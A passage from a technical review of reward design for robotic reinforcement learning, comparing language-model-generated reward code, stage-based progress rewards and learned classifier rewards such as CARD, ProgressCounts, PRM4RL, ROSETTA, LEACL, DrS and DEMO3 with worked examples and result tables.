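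Dividing by the length is meant to be fair to successes, because they often end the episode early and so have less time to collect rewards. But training maximizes the total return, not the average. Consider again the brick-stacking reward that pays 0.25 per time step for holding the brick and 1 for a stack that ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, two recordings would get these values:

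| Recording | Return | Return per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the brick for 20 steps, then stacks it | 5.4 | 0.26 |
| Holds the brick for all 150 steps | 19.5 | 0.13 |

This reward would pass the check because the successful rollout has the higher average reward, but the arm would learn to keep holding the brick. Comparing total returns would reveal the mistake. The check also requires at least one successful rollout, so it doesn't help when every early policy scores zero.

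On the 12 simulated tasks that Sun and colleagues tested, CARD did at least about as well as the other automatic methods, including Eureka. It matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of them. The tasks included pressing a handle, opening a window and picking up a cube, but no stacking. The savings were large:

| Method | Tokens per task | Programs that failed to run |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, without feedback | 1,724 | 48% |
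| Language to Rewards | 2,311 | 6% |
| CARD | 14,182 | 12% |
| Eureka | 662,883 | 17% |

CARD used about 47 times fewer tokens than Eureka. A token is a short piece of text, typically part of a word, and is the usual unit for measuring how much a language model reads and writes. The figures for both come from one run per task, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

In the task of unlocking a door, GPT-4 revised its reward twice in response to feedback. The first version included turning the lock only as a comment in the code, with no formula. The first revision added a formula, but the results did not improve. In the second revision, after a failed ranking check, GPT-4 removed the turning term and added a reward of 10 for completing the task. The success rate then rose considerably.

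### One reward and a very large bonus

Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, avoid revisions altogether. In their system, ARCHIE, GPT-4 writes the dense terms freely, but a fixed formula sets the reward for success:

$$R_{\text{success}} = 10 \cdot T \cdot \max(b, 1)$$

$T$ is the maximum number of time steps in an episode, and $b$ is the sum of all positive terms at the moment of success. This is meant to make success worth at least ten times as much as all the reward the robot could have collected on the way.

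For a brick-stacking episode of 150 steps, the bonus would be at least 1,500. Under the assumptions used earlier for the held brick, trying to stack it then becomes worthwhile once the success rate reaches about 1.8%. The formula therefore has the same effect as raising the last weight, but GPT-4 doesn't have to guess the number.

The tenfold guarantee assumes that every positive term is at least as high at the end of the task as at any earlier point. Tasks that end with letting go of an object break this assumption, because the reward for gripping disappears when the fingers open. The margin is usually large enough to make up for this loss. The completion bonus is always at least $10\,T$, so the robot could collect more along the way only if its positive terms added up to more than 10 per time step.

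The formula has no effect until the robot first succeeds, so the robot still needs GPT-4's dense terms to reach that first success. Very large rewards may also be harder for the critic to learn, as the comparison of old and new Meta-World rewards suggested.

GPT-4 also writes the success test. The user describes in words what counts as success and failure, including the geometry, and GPT-4 turns this into code. This removes one of the last parts a programmer had to supply for each task. But if GPT-4 misunderstands the description, the same mistake can enter both the reward and the test, and a high success rate won't reveal it.

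Turcato and colleagues trained policies for ten simulated tasks with one or both arms of an ABB YuMi robot, including pushing, picking and inserting objects. Policies trained with ARCHIE's rewards succeeded on all ten tasks, with high success rates on most. Those trained with simple hand-written rewards based on distance solved only a few. When GPT-4 wrote code to control the robot directly, with no training, it solved none.

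The researchers also demonstrated some of the tasks on a real YuMi, which followed trajectories produced by the simulated policies. These demonstrations show that the movements are physically possible, but they don't measure how often the real robot succeeds. Turcato and colleagues cite DrEureka, a 2024 system that applied Eureka to walking on real hardware, and say they knew of no such application to manipulation.

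### How much the prompt, the model and chance matter

The same method can produce a good reward on one run and a useless one on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. Turcato and colleagues ran the most careful test of this, using a simple two-dimensional world in which a point can grasp, lift, slide and place a block. For each of three tasks, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards from a prompt that included the success formula and ten from the same prompt without it. They then trained ten policies with each reward, starting from different random parameters. The policies solved all three tasks consistently when the prompt included the formula, but results varied widely when it didn't.

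A smaller experiment shows how sensitive training can be to a single number. A point moved across a plane toward a target. At every step it lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target and received a constant bonus, whatever it did. It learned much better with a bonus of 1 than with a bonus of 10. Turcato and colleagues explain that a large bonus makes differences in distance look small. Another possible reason is that their training algorithm ends the episode on success, so a point that reached the target would lose the remaining bonuses.

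When Yu and colleagues removed most of the written rules from their prompts, such as the one against inventing new functions, the system solved fewer tasks. They generated ten programs for each task and ran each one 50 times. The full system depended less on choosing the best of the ten programs than a version without the motion description step did, so that step made the results more consistent as well as better.

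The share of faulty programs depends on the setup. Xie and colleagues found errors in 10% of Text2Reward's programs before repair, while Sun and colleagues found them in 48% using the same method with a later version of GPT-4 and their own set of tasks. They traced many of the errors to variables that didn't exist. A model can easily fix this kind of mistake using error messages, so it matters less than a program that runs but rewards the wrong thing.

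More revisions don't always help. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a third revision improved the rewards for unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole, but made the results considerably worse for pressing a handle from the side and turning a faucet. A system should therefore keep earlier versions of the reward code and return to one if the success rate drops.

The choice of model also made a clear difference. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 in CARD, the success rate fell on all three tasks they tried, and by a large margin on two. Eureka also did worse with GPT-3.5, but Ma and colleagues found that it still matched or beat expert rewards on most of the Isaac tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Eureka discards 15 of every 16 programs, so it can work even when the model is often wrong, while CARD depends on each program it writes.

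All of these measurements used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Newer models write much better code, so the error rates probably overstate how often a system built today would make mistakes. Even with better code, finding out whether a reward works still requires training a policy, and a yes-or-no success test still provides little information when every policy fails.

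## Language models that split the task into stages

A language model writing a reward as a weighted sum often picks the right terms but gets the numbers wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for example, a model wrote a reward for a simulated walker and correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height as terms. But its formula rewarded the walker for not walking, and it penalized speeds above 1 m/s and heights above 1.2 m, both of which the task allows.

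In some newer systems, the language model only lists the stages and writes a progress measure for each, and a fixed formula turns these into a reward. This is easier than writing the whole reward function because the model doesn't have to balance the parts against each other. The right weight for grasping depends on the other weights, the discount factor and how often the robot drops things, whereas a progress measure only has to rise as its stage advances. A mix-up of units also does little harm if progress is measured as a distance divided by its starting value, since this ratio is the same in centimeters as in meters. In a weighted sum, using centimeters instead of meters would make the distance term 100 times larger.

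According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), writing rewards as code shifts much of the work to splitting up the task, choosing what to measure, and getting reliable access to the state.

### Rewarding rarely visited states

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProgressCounts, a method that removes the weights between stages. The method gives GPT-4 Turbo a one-sentence task description, the simulator's code for the state, and a few helper functions for computing distances and angles. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a short function that returns one number per stage and specifies whether that number should rise or fall. For a task in which two hands swing a cup into position, the numbers were the average distance from the hands to the handles and the angle between the cup and its target orientation.

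A fixed program then rescales each number using the values at the start of training and divides it into steps. In a task with two stages, the first gets 20 steps and the second gets 1,000, so that the robot explores more finely near the goal. The program adds up the steps reached in both stages, and all states with the same total form a group. The robot receives the sparse reward plus a bonus that depends on how often it has visited the group:

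$$r_t = r^{\text{sparse}}_t + \lambda\, n(g_{t+1}), \qquad n(g) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{c(g)}}$$

Here $g_{t+1}$ is the group of the new state, $c(g)$ is the number of visits to a group so far, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. For brick stacking, the counts partway through training might look like this:

| Situation | Visits so far | Relative bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers far from the brick | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
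| Brick in the hand, far from its place | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Brick halfway to its place | 100 | 0.1 |
| Brick just above its place | 1 | 1 |

If the arm hovers above the second brick for 10,000 time steps, the bonus there also falls to 0.01, and any group it has visited less often offers a larger bonus. The arm therefore can't keep earning the same reward by staying at an intermediate stage, as it could under the weighted sum. The bonuses are also small. In the experiments, they averaged 0.001 per time step, while the sparse reward was scaled by 0.05, so a success was worth about 50 average bonuses.

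However, the formula does not enforce an order. A cup that has turned 2% of the way with no hand near it has a total of 20, the same as an unturned cup with both hands on the handles, so both situations fall in the same group and get the same bonus.

### Four reward samples instead of 80

Sarukkai and colleagues tested the method on the same 20 two-handed tasks as Eureka. For each task, GPT-4 wrote four progress functions, and the researchers kept the one that produced the best policy. They count 80 reward functions per task for Eureka, which is 20 times as many. The true ratio may be higher, because they appear to have taken Eureka's scores from its original paper, which reports the best of five searches of 80 reward functions each.

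| Task | ProgressCounts | Progress paid directly | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a cup into position | 97% | 99% | 66% |
| Take the cap off a bottle | 94% | 4% | 32% |
| Bring a kettle's spout to a bucket | 99% | 0% | 89% |
| Put an object in a bucket | 99% | 98% | 50% |
| Lift a pot | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Stack two blocks | 5% | 0% | 14% |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 59% | 45% | 56% |

(Another table in the paper gives 83% for the kettle.) The average is only slightly higher than Eureka's, so the main gain is in efficiency. Human-written dense rewards averaged 13 points lower than ProgressCounts. The middle column shows results when the robot received the progress values directly as a dense reward, which brought back the problem of balancing the stages. These figures come from one training run per task, so individual entries are uncertain.

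Block stacking, the task closest to the brick example, remained unsolved. This may be because the prompt allows for only one or two stages, while two hands stacking two blocks have to reach for, grasp and place each block.

The savings also allow longer training runs. On a task in which both hands throw an object to each other at the same time, every method scored close to zero. Sarukkai and colleagues then used Eureka's whole training budget on four progress functions, training each policy for 2 billion time steps instead of 100 million, and the best policy reached 55%.

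The method still has one weight, $\lambda$, but its value was the same for all 20 tasks. Making it ten times larger or smaller had little effect on two of the three tasks checked. On the third, catching a thrown object, the smaller value cut the success rate from 76% to 40%.

In one experiment, removing the helper functions from the prompt lowered the success rate for catching from 76% to zero. GPT-4 had added a second stage, in which the object slows down for a soft catch, although the success test doesn't require this. The method divides the last stage into the finest steps, so most of the groups now differed only in the object's speed.

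In the other experiment, GPT-4 had to define the groups for the cup task itself. It required both hands to be within 5 centimeters of the handles and the cup to be within about 6 degrees of its target, although the success test allows an error of 45 degrees. It then multiplied the three yes-or-no results, which left only two groups, finished and unfinished, so the bonus gave no guidance before the task was finished. The success rate dropped from 97% to zero. GPT-4 had picked sensible quantities in both versions, and only the numbers were wrong.

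### Stage number plus progress

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, combine two structures that people used to fill in by hand, the stage-indexed reward and potential-based shaping. In their system, PRM4RL, GPT-4o lists the stages as short phrases such as "grasp object". It also writes a function that works out the current stage $k$ from the state, and a progress measure $b$ between 0 and 1 for each stage. The sum of the two serves as the potential:

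$$\Phi(s) = k(s) + b(s), \qquad r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + r_{\text{bonus}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from 90% of stage 1 to the start of stage 2 gives a reward of 0.99 × 2 − 1.9 = 0.08. Waiting halfway through stage 2 gives a penalty of 0.025 per time step, and dropping the object gives a penalty roughly equal to the progress lost. The policy also receives the current stage's description as a list of numbers, as in *ARM-FM*.

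Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on ten Meta-World tasks and five from ManiSkill, with five training runs each. They compared it with rewards from Text2Reward, with the expert rewards supplied by the simulators, and with ELLM, which here rewarded the robot only for completing stages. PRM4RL did best on nearly all tasks. It succeeded almost every time at picking an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright, while the other methods' success rates stayed below 15%. The comparison did not include Eureka or ProgressCounts.

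Removing parts of the method shows what each one contributes:

- With the expert reward in place of the generated one, the success rate fell considerably.
- Without the stage descriptions, the policies learned more slowly. They also did worse on tasks they had not trained on, for example when a policy trained to open a faucet had to close a drawer.
- With progress itself as the reward, instead of changes in progress, the success rate first rose and then fell, while the total reward kept growing.

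The last result is the held brick again, this time with stages written by a language model.

### A generated progress function with mistakes

Zhang and colleagues name errors by the language model as a limitation, but they didn't test what happens when the stages or progress measures are wrong. Their appendix gives an example function for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. GPT-4o's four stages are sensible (move to the object, grasp it, move to the goal, release it), but its progress measures are not.

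Suppose that the goal is 20 centimeters to the side of the object. Working through the printed code gives these potentials:

| Situation | Potential $\Phi$ |
|---|---|
| Hand 40 cm from the object | 0 |
| Empty hand 25 cm above the object | 1.59 |
| Hand at the object, ready to lift it | 1.09 |
| Object lifted by 1 cm | about −17 |
| Object halfway to the goal | about 2 |
| Object at the goal | 1 |

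While the hand is more than 30 centimeters away, the code compares two distances that are equal until the object moves, so the robot gets no reward for approaching the object. The grasping measure uses the hand's height instead of the object's, so lowering the hand to grasp reduces the potential. The carrying measure divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has already moved, not by the original distance to the goal. The result is a large negative number just after liftoff, and the robot loses about 18 points in the time step that lifts the object. At the goal, the code sets the total to 1 instead of 4, and it counts the object as released without checking the gripper.

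Under the conditions for potential-based shaping, these mistakes can't change which policy is best, but they can make that policy much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used this function to train any of the policies they report. Calculating the potential along one successful recording and checking whether it rises would catch most of the errors.

### Stages from a person's remarks

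All of these methods start from a fixed task description. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, start from what people say after watching a robot, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." Their system writes a new reward for each remark in three steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at images and data from the last attempt and rewrites the remark as a clear request. For "no, get it to the center", it has to work out what "it" is, and remember that the person had earlier asked for the robot to start further back.
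2. GPT-4o plans the stages in words. Each stage has to be a single outcome, such as the bottle being inside the drawer.
3. Another model, o1-mini, turns the plan into reward code and then revises it in response to a series of review questions. The system trains policies with up to three versions of the code, and the person picks the best video.

The instructions for writing the code include many of the fixes that designers once made by hand. A stage's reward should start only when the earlier stages are complete, and the maximum reward should be about the same for each stage. The reward should never fall as the task advances, so a robot that has put an object down and let go should keep the reward for grasping it. ManiSkill's programmers applied the same idea when they added a constant to their cabinet reward.

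Srivastava and colleagues collected 116 remarks, in sequences of two to four, in five simulated environments. After 86% of the remarks, the person was more satisfied with the new policy than with the old one. The policies' average success rate was 87%. Experts rated the stage plans at 87% of the maximum score for short tasks and 90% for longer ones. Without the planning step, the satisfaction score was 22% lower.

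ROSETTA also satisfied people more often than Eureka and Text2Reward, especially when a remark changed the task. When the remark only corrected a mistake, the three methods did about equally well. Each method had only one round per remark, which put Eureka and Text2Reward at a disadvantage because both rely on repeated revisions.

The human ratings revealed problems that the success rate missed. ROSETTA writes the success test together with the reward, so if it ignores a remark and barely changes the old code, the policy can score highly at the wrong task. People also sometimes preferred policies with lower success rates. One person wanted the robot to push a ball to a place next to a bin instead of picking it up, and preferred a policy that pushed gently but never got the ball there, with a success rate of zero, to policies that carried it there. Only 66% of the policies that people chose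 had the highest success rate among the options.

Errors can also pass from one reward to the next. One reward for picking up an apple set the target 10 centimeters too high, but the robot still learned the task, partly by luck. The next reward had the same offset, and the robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough and never succeeded.

### Easier tasks instead of denser rewards

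*LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to split the task into stages, but the model doesn't write progress measures. The robot receives only a sparse reward of 1 for completing a stage. The model designs easier versions of each stage so that the robot can reach that reward.

GPT-4o mini first lists the stages and translates each into a formal description, using a supplied set of yes-or-no tests. For example, `Open(drawer, 0.3)` is true once the drawer is open more than 30 centimeters. The model then chooses which quantities to vary, such as the cabinet's position or how far the drawer has to open, and lists settings from easy to hard. A standard curriculum algorithm uses this information to choose the practice tasks. A robot might start by opening the drawer 2 centimeters, which it can do by accident, and work up to 30.

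Heravi and colleagues tested this on five simulated household tasks. A sparse reward for the whole task, without stages, gave a success rate of zero on all five. The other results were:

| Task | Stages without a curriculum | Hand-written dense rewards | Human curriculum | LEACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 12% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 0% | 30% | 86% | 89% |
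| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 8% | 21% | 80% | 61% |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0% | 0% | 89% | 76% |

The first column of results shows that splitting the task isn't enough on its own. People had defined the stages in that version, but even a short stage such as grasping a handle was too hard to complete by chance. The human curriculum did better than LEACL on three tasks, though experts needed several attempts to design it.

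Heravi and colleagues observed that dense rewards often produced sloppy movements that made progress on the task without meeting all of its conditions. Small choices had visible effects, such as whether the lifting reward used the gripper's height or the object's. The progress function that GPT-4o wrote for PRM4RL mixed up these two heights.

The table doesn't show that a curriculum beats generated rewards, because Heravi and colleagues wrote the dense rewards themselves. They treat these rewards as a likely upper limit for what a language model could write, but Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert rewards on most of its tasks, so that assumption is doubtful. The hand-written rewards also gave very uneven results between training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±51 points on the ketchup task.

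### What each method assumes

All four methods read the positions of objects from a simulator during training. To run ROSETTA's policies on a real arm, Srivastava and colleagues estimated the positions of colored cubes from a single camera image. The arm succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after the first remark and 80% after the second. Estimating positions this way worked because the policies needed only a few of them as input. A system called VLLR checks the stages from images instead.

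The methods differ more in how they treat the order of the stages:

| Method | What sets the order | What happens if a finished stage comes undone |
|---|---|---|
| ProgressCounts | Nothing, although the last stage has the finest steps | The robot moves to another group and gets that group's bonus |
| PRM4RL | A chain of tests on the current state | The robot loses the progress it was paid for |
| ROSETTA | Conditions in the reward code | It depends on the conditions in the code |
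| LEACL | The sequence in which the robot practices the stages | Nothing, unless the test for a later stage checks the earlier one |

PRM4RL also relies on the current state to show which stages are complete, as does ROSETTA for short tasks. Srivastava and colleagues found a case where the current state doesn't show this. When someone asked the robot to pause 2 centimeters above a ball and then continue downward, the most successful policies stopped above the ball and stayed there. Like the weighing task, this request requires memory, which a reward machine could supply.

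LEACL needs the most preparation. Someone has to supply the vocabulary of tests, and Heravi and colleagues had to add adjustable versions to the simulator's own set. The simulator must also be able to start an episode at any stage, which is much harder to do with real objects.

### When the list leaves out a stage

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a closed drawer, and the model lists four stages: reach the cube, grasp it, carry it to the drawer, and release it. The list omits opening the drawer, so the robot can carry the cube only as far as the drawer's front, say 80% of the way.

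Under a reward that pays the stage number plus progress at every time step, pressing the cube against the closed drawer earns 2.8, because two stages are complete and the third is at 0.8. Finishing the task earns 4. Opening the drawer first earns nothing and delays everything else by $m$ steps. Ignoring the rewards collected on the way, and assuming a long episode, this is worthwhile only if

$$0.99^m \times 4 > 2.8$$

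which means that the robot has to open the drawer in 35 steps or fewer. At 50 milliseconds per step, that is less than two seconds. A slower robot earns more by pressing the cube against the drawer forever, even if it already knows how to do the whole task.

The other methods fail in different ways:

- With PRM4RL, opening the drawer remains part of the best policy, since pressing the cube against the front earns nothing extra. But no reward leads the robot to the handle, so it has to discover the missing stage by chance.
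- With ProgressCounts, the bonus at the drawer's front shrinks with every visit. The progress measures don't include the drawer, so opening it doesn't lead to a new group either. Once the drawer happens to be open, though, the cube can reach groups that the robot has never visited, and the bonus there is large.
- With LEACL, the robot never completes the carrying stage, however long it practices, unless some practice tasks begin with the drawer open. A success rate that stays at zero for one stage at least tells the designer where to look.

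With ROSETTA, the omission may not show up in the success rate, because the same model also writes the success test. In a similar case, a person asked the robot to let go of a ball after placing it in a bin, but the robot lifted the ball above the bin and held on to it. This is probably because the planning instructions for short tasks forbid any stage that releases an object, since the researchers had found that letting go is difficult to learn. The person then asked for the ball to go in the corner of the bin, and the robot still held it in the air. The ball reached the corner only after the person's third remark, which told the robot to put it straight down.

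## Learning a reward for each stage from trials

A language model can choose sensible stages and still get the progress formulas wrong. The alternative is to train a network on recordings of the task and use its output as the reward, in place of a progress formula.

### Inferring a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behavior earns the highest return. As Fu, Luo and Levine explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), many different rewards can make the same behavior optimal. For example, adding a potential-based shaping term doesn't change which policy is best, so it's impossible to tell from demonstrations whether the expert's reward contained one. The search can also be slow, because many algorithms train a new policy for each candidate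 reward.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this by training the policy and a classifier together. Their method, GAIL, has a classifier network that receives a state and an action and outputs $D$, the probability that they come from the expert. The program repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
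2. The program updates the classifier so that it separates these recordings from the demonstrations more accurately.
3. The program updates the policy to increase a reward computed from $D$.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives an example of such a reward:

$$r(s,a) = -\ln\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

The robot gets a higher reward when its behavior looks more like the expert's. As the policy improves, the classifier has to detect smaller differences between the two.

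### Why the reward wears out

If the program trains on equal amounts of expert and robot data, the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a) + p_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are how often the expert and the robot take this action in this state. The reward therefore depends on how the two compare:

| How often the robot does this | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth as often as the expert | 0.9 | 2.30 |
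| As often as the expert | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Nine times as often as the expert | 0.1 | 0.11 |

An arm that rarely lifts the brick at first gets a reward of 2.30 for lifting it, which is a strong incentive. Once it lifts the brick as often as the expert does, that reward drops to 0.69, as does the reward for everything else the arm and the expert have in common. This is the desired result for imitation, and Ho and Ermon treat a classifier that can't tell the policy from the expert as a sign that the policy has matched the expert.

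The problem appears when someone saves the final classifier and uses it to train a new robot. The new robot gets 0.69 each for reaching, holding and stacking, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Fu and colleagues call GAIL's classifier unsuitable as a reward for this reason. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise states that a converged classifier can't train a policy from scratch.

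Fu and colleagues propose a classifier with a reward inside it:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the current policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. When $D$ settles at one half, $e^{f}$ equals $\pi(a|s)$, so $f$ still differs between good and bad actions even though $D$ no longer does. They also split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term, and prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. But the method learns only from how the expert and the robot differ, and does not use the stages of a task.

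### Success against failure

DrS, a method by Mu, Liu and Su, also uses classifiers, but trains them to separate successful episodes from failed ones. That difference remains as the policy improves, because the program keeps old episodes and always trains on both kinds. The program can also store demonstrations as successful episodes.

For a task with several stages, Mu and colleagues train one classifier per stage. The program labels each episode with the highest stage it reached. The classifier for stage $k$ then learns to separate episodes that got past stage $k$ from those that didn't. Suppose that brick stacking has stage 0 (brick on the table), stage 1 (brick in the gripper), stage 2 (brick in place but still in the gripper) and a finished state, numbered 3. The episodes would count as follows:

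| What the arm achieves | Classifier 0 | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grasps the brick | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Grasps it but never puts it in place | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Puts it in place but doesn't let go | Success | Success | Failure |
| Completes the stack | Success | Success | Success |

An episode that ends with a grasp fails at the whole task, but it gives classifier 0 an example of success. Classifier 0 can therefore guide the arm toward the brick long before the arm has stacked anything.

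### Keeping the stages in order

The result is a stage-indexed reward in which the current stage's classifier supplies the progress score:

$$R(s') = k + \alpha \tanh\big(f_k(s')\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action, $k$ is its stage, and $f_k$ is the raw output of the classifier, which can be any number. $\tanh$ maps this output to between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the result can add or subtract.

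If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, every state in a later stage has a higher reward than every state in an earlier one. To see this, take a state $x$ in stage $k$ and a state $y$ in a later stage $j$. Because $\tanh$ never reaches −1 or 1, $R(x)$ is less than $k + \alpha$ and $R(y)$ is more than $j - \alpha$. Since $j$ is at least $k + 1$,

$$R(y) - R(x) > (j - \alpha) - (k + \alpha) \ge 1 - 2\alpha$$

which is above zero for any $\alpha$ below 1/2, however bad the classifiers are.

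Mu and colleagues use $\alpha = 1/3$, which gives these rewards:

| Classifier output as a probability of getting past the stage | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −0.32 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| 27% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 73% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 88% | 0.32 | 1.32 | 2.32 |

(The percentages assume that $f_k$ is the logarithm of the odds, the usual raw output of a classifier like this.) The gap between neighboring stages is always more than 1/3.

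Summing the outputs of all the classifiers, instead of using only the current stage's, gave much worse results. The earlier calculation about risky attempts still applies to the DrS reward, because the robot receives that reward at every time step.

### Tests on new objects

Mu and colleagues wanted a reward that would work for objects it had never been trained on. They first trained a policy and the classifiers together on one set of objects. They then froze the reward and used it to train new policies from scratch on different objects, all in simulation:

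| Task | Tests that separate the stages | Objects for learning the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and hold it at a point in the air | Object grasped; object within 2.5 cm of the goal; robot and object still | 74 | About 1,600 |
| Turn on a faucet | Handle moving; handle at its target angle | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | Handle grasped; door open far enough; door still | 4 doors | 6 doors |

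On all three tasks, the learned reward trained better policies than using only the stage number $k$ as the reward, which had limited success. On the first two, the learned reward did about as well as ManiSkill's hand-written rewards. On the cabinet task, the hand-written reward, which took more than 100 lines of code, apparently did better.

The comparison with the stage number may exaggerate the benefit of the classifiers. All the policies were trained with a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward 20 time steps away counted for about 1% of its value. With that discount factor, a reward that changes only between stages gives very little guidance, while one that varies at every step can still work well.

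Two other learned rewards never produced a success. VICE-RAQ trains a classifier to separate successful states from all others. It failed even on the objects used for learning the reward, perhaps because nearly every state early in training is far from success and gets a similarly low reward. ORIL learns from a fixed set of recordings. The robot soon reached states the recordings didn't cover and learned to exploit errors in the reward there.

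The GAIL results test the argument about one half most directly. On the original objects, GAIL's policy eventually succeeded about as often as DrS's. Mu and colleagues then added GAIL's final reward to the stage number, trying several weightings, but none of the resulting rewards could train new policies on the new objects.

The cabinet results leave out cabinets with a single door. A robot easily learns from a sparse reward to open these by kicking the side of the door. The kick passes the success test, which requires only that the door is open far enough and has stopped moving. The test would have to require using the handle if that were the intended behavior.

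### Too few stages

Mu and colleagues tested how much the division into stages matters by merging some of the picking task's three stages: approaching the object, moving it to the goal, and coming to a stop. With two stages, the learned reward still trained policies for new objects, but more slowly. Keeping the stop as a separate stage worked slightly better than keeping the approach separate.

When all three were merged into a single classifier, the reward failed on the new objects. The policy trained alongside that classifier still learned the task on the original objects, so success in the first phase doesn't guarantee a reusable reward. This is probably because a classifier still in training can adapt to the policy's latest mistakes, whereas a frozen one has to guide an untrained policy through the whole task.

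One classifier was enough for shorter tasks. On a grid of 17 by 17 squares, an agent had to pass through gates to reach a goal in the top room. The reward function took as input the agent's position, the goal's position and the nine squares around the agent. When the researchers moved the gates, reusing the old policy would not have worked, but a new policy trained with the old reward still reached the goal, because the reward was higher for moving up and going through any gate in view.

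The exact boundary between stages mattered less than the number of stages. The object counted as being at the goal when it was within 2.5 centimeters of it, and loosening this threshold to 5 or 10 centimeters made little difference to training. The success test stayed the same, so the highest reward still required the original precision.

### Learning the reward from camera images

The classifiers in most of these experiments received exact positions from the simulator. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to camera images. Its system, DEMO3, includes a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions so that the robot can plan. The stage classifiers use the world model's compressed description of the image, and the reward has the same form as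 in DrS, with $\alpha$ at most 1/3.

DEMO3 first trains a policy to imitate between 5 and 100 demonstrations, depending on the task. This policy collects the early data, and planning gradually takes over. Half of each training batch initially comes from the demonstrations. The table shows average success rates on 16 simulated tasks, over five runs each:

| Method | ManiSkill arms | Meta-World | ManiSkill humanoids | Robosuite |
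|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMO3 | 76% | 78% | 92% | 88% |
| MoDem, with demonstrations and a sparse reward | 34% | 71% | 42% | 25% |
| LaNE, with a reward for staying near the demonstrations | 4% | 8% | 4% | 91% |
| Imitation only | 8% | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| TD-MPC2, with no demonstrations | 0% | 16% | 17% | 0% |

Another method matched DEMO3 only on the Robosuite tasks, which had one stage each. On these tasks, LaNE also had the advantage of a pretrained image network.

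The learned reward accounts for only part of the improvement. On the ManiSkill arm tasks, imitation and the extra use of demonstrations brought a large gain without it. The learned reward mattered most on longer tasks, such as inserting a peg, and when there were few demonstrations. On cube stacking and peg insertion, DEMO3 with two stages learned almost as fast as it did with a hand-written dense reward. López Escoriza and colleagues used each learned reward only in the run that learned it, so their results don't show whether these rewards could train a new policy, as the rewards from DrS could.

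### What people still have to write

Both methods need people to supply a stage indicator for every stage, which is much less work than writing a dense reward. For the cabinet, the indicators take seven lines of code, with one adjustable number that Mu and colleagues left at its default. The tests for an open door and for a door at rest come from the success test.

Even these seven lines contain a decision about the order of the stages. If the door is open far enough, the code counts the handle as grasped, even if the robot isn't touching it. Without this rule, a robot that opened the door and let go would fall back to the first stage and lose most of its reward. But the rule also gives full credit to a robot that kicks the door open without grasping the handle.

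The proof about $\alpha$ also depends on the indicators. If an indicator detects a grasp too early, the reward jumps by at least 1/3, and no classifier can correct it. The indicators in DrS depend only on the current state, so they couldn't check whether a robot had weighed a brick before stacking it. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) describes a detector that keeps track of earlier stages and starts checking for a stage only after confirming the one before.

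That detector still reads the simulator's exact state during training. On a physical robot, touch sensors could detect a grasp and cameras could track the object, but someone has to set these up for each task. Mu and colleagues suggest that language models could write the indicators, and report that ChatGPT proposed stages much like their own.

### Inferring the stages from videos

*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written indicators with a network trained on expert videos. A vision-language model, Qwen3, uses frames from each video to divide it into stages, and gives the first and last frame of each stage. Different videos of the same task may be divided into different numbers of stages, so the program uses a typical number, $K$.

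These labels train two networks. One looks at a short sequence of recent frames and outputs the current stage $k$, from 0 to $K-1$. The other outputs a progress estimate $p$ between 0 and 1 within that stage, using time as its guide, so a frame halfway through a stage in an expert video counts as 0.5. The reward of the system, STDR, is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task is complete} \\[2pt] \dfrac{k + p}{K} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

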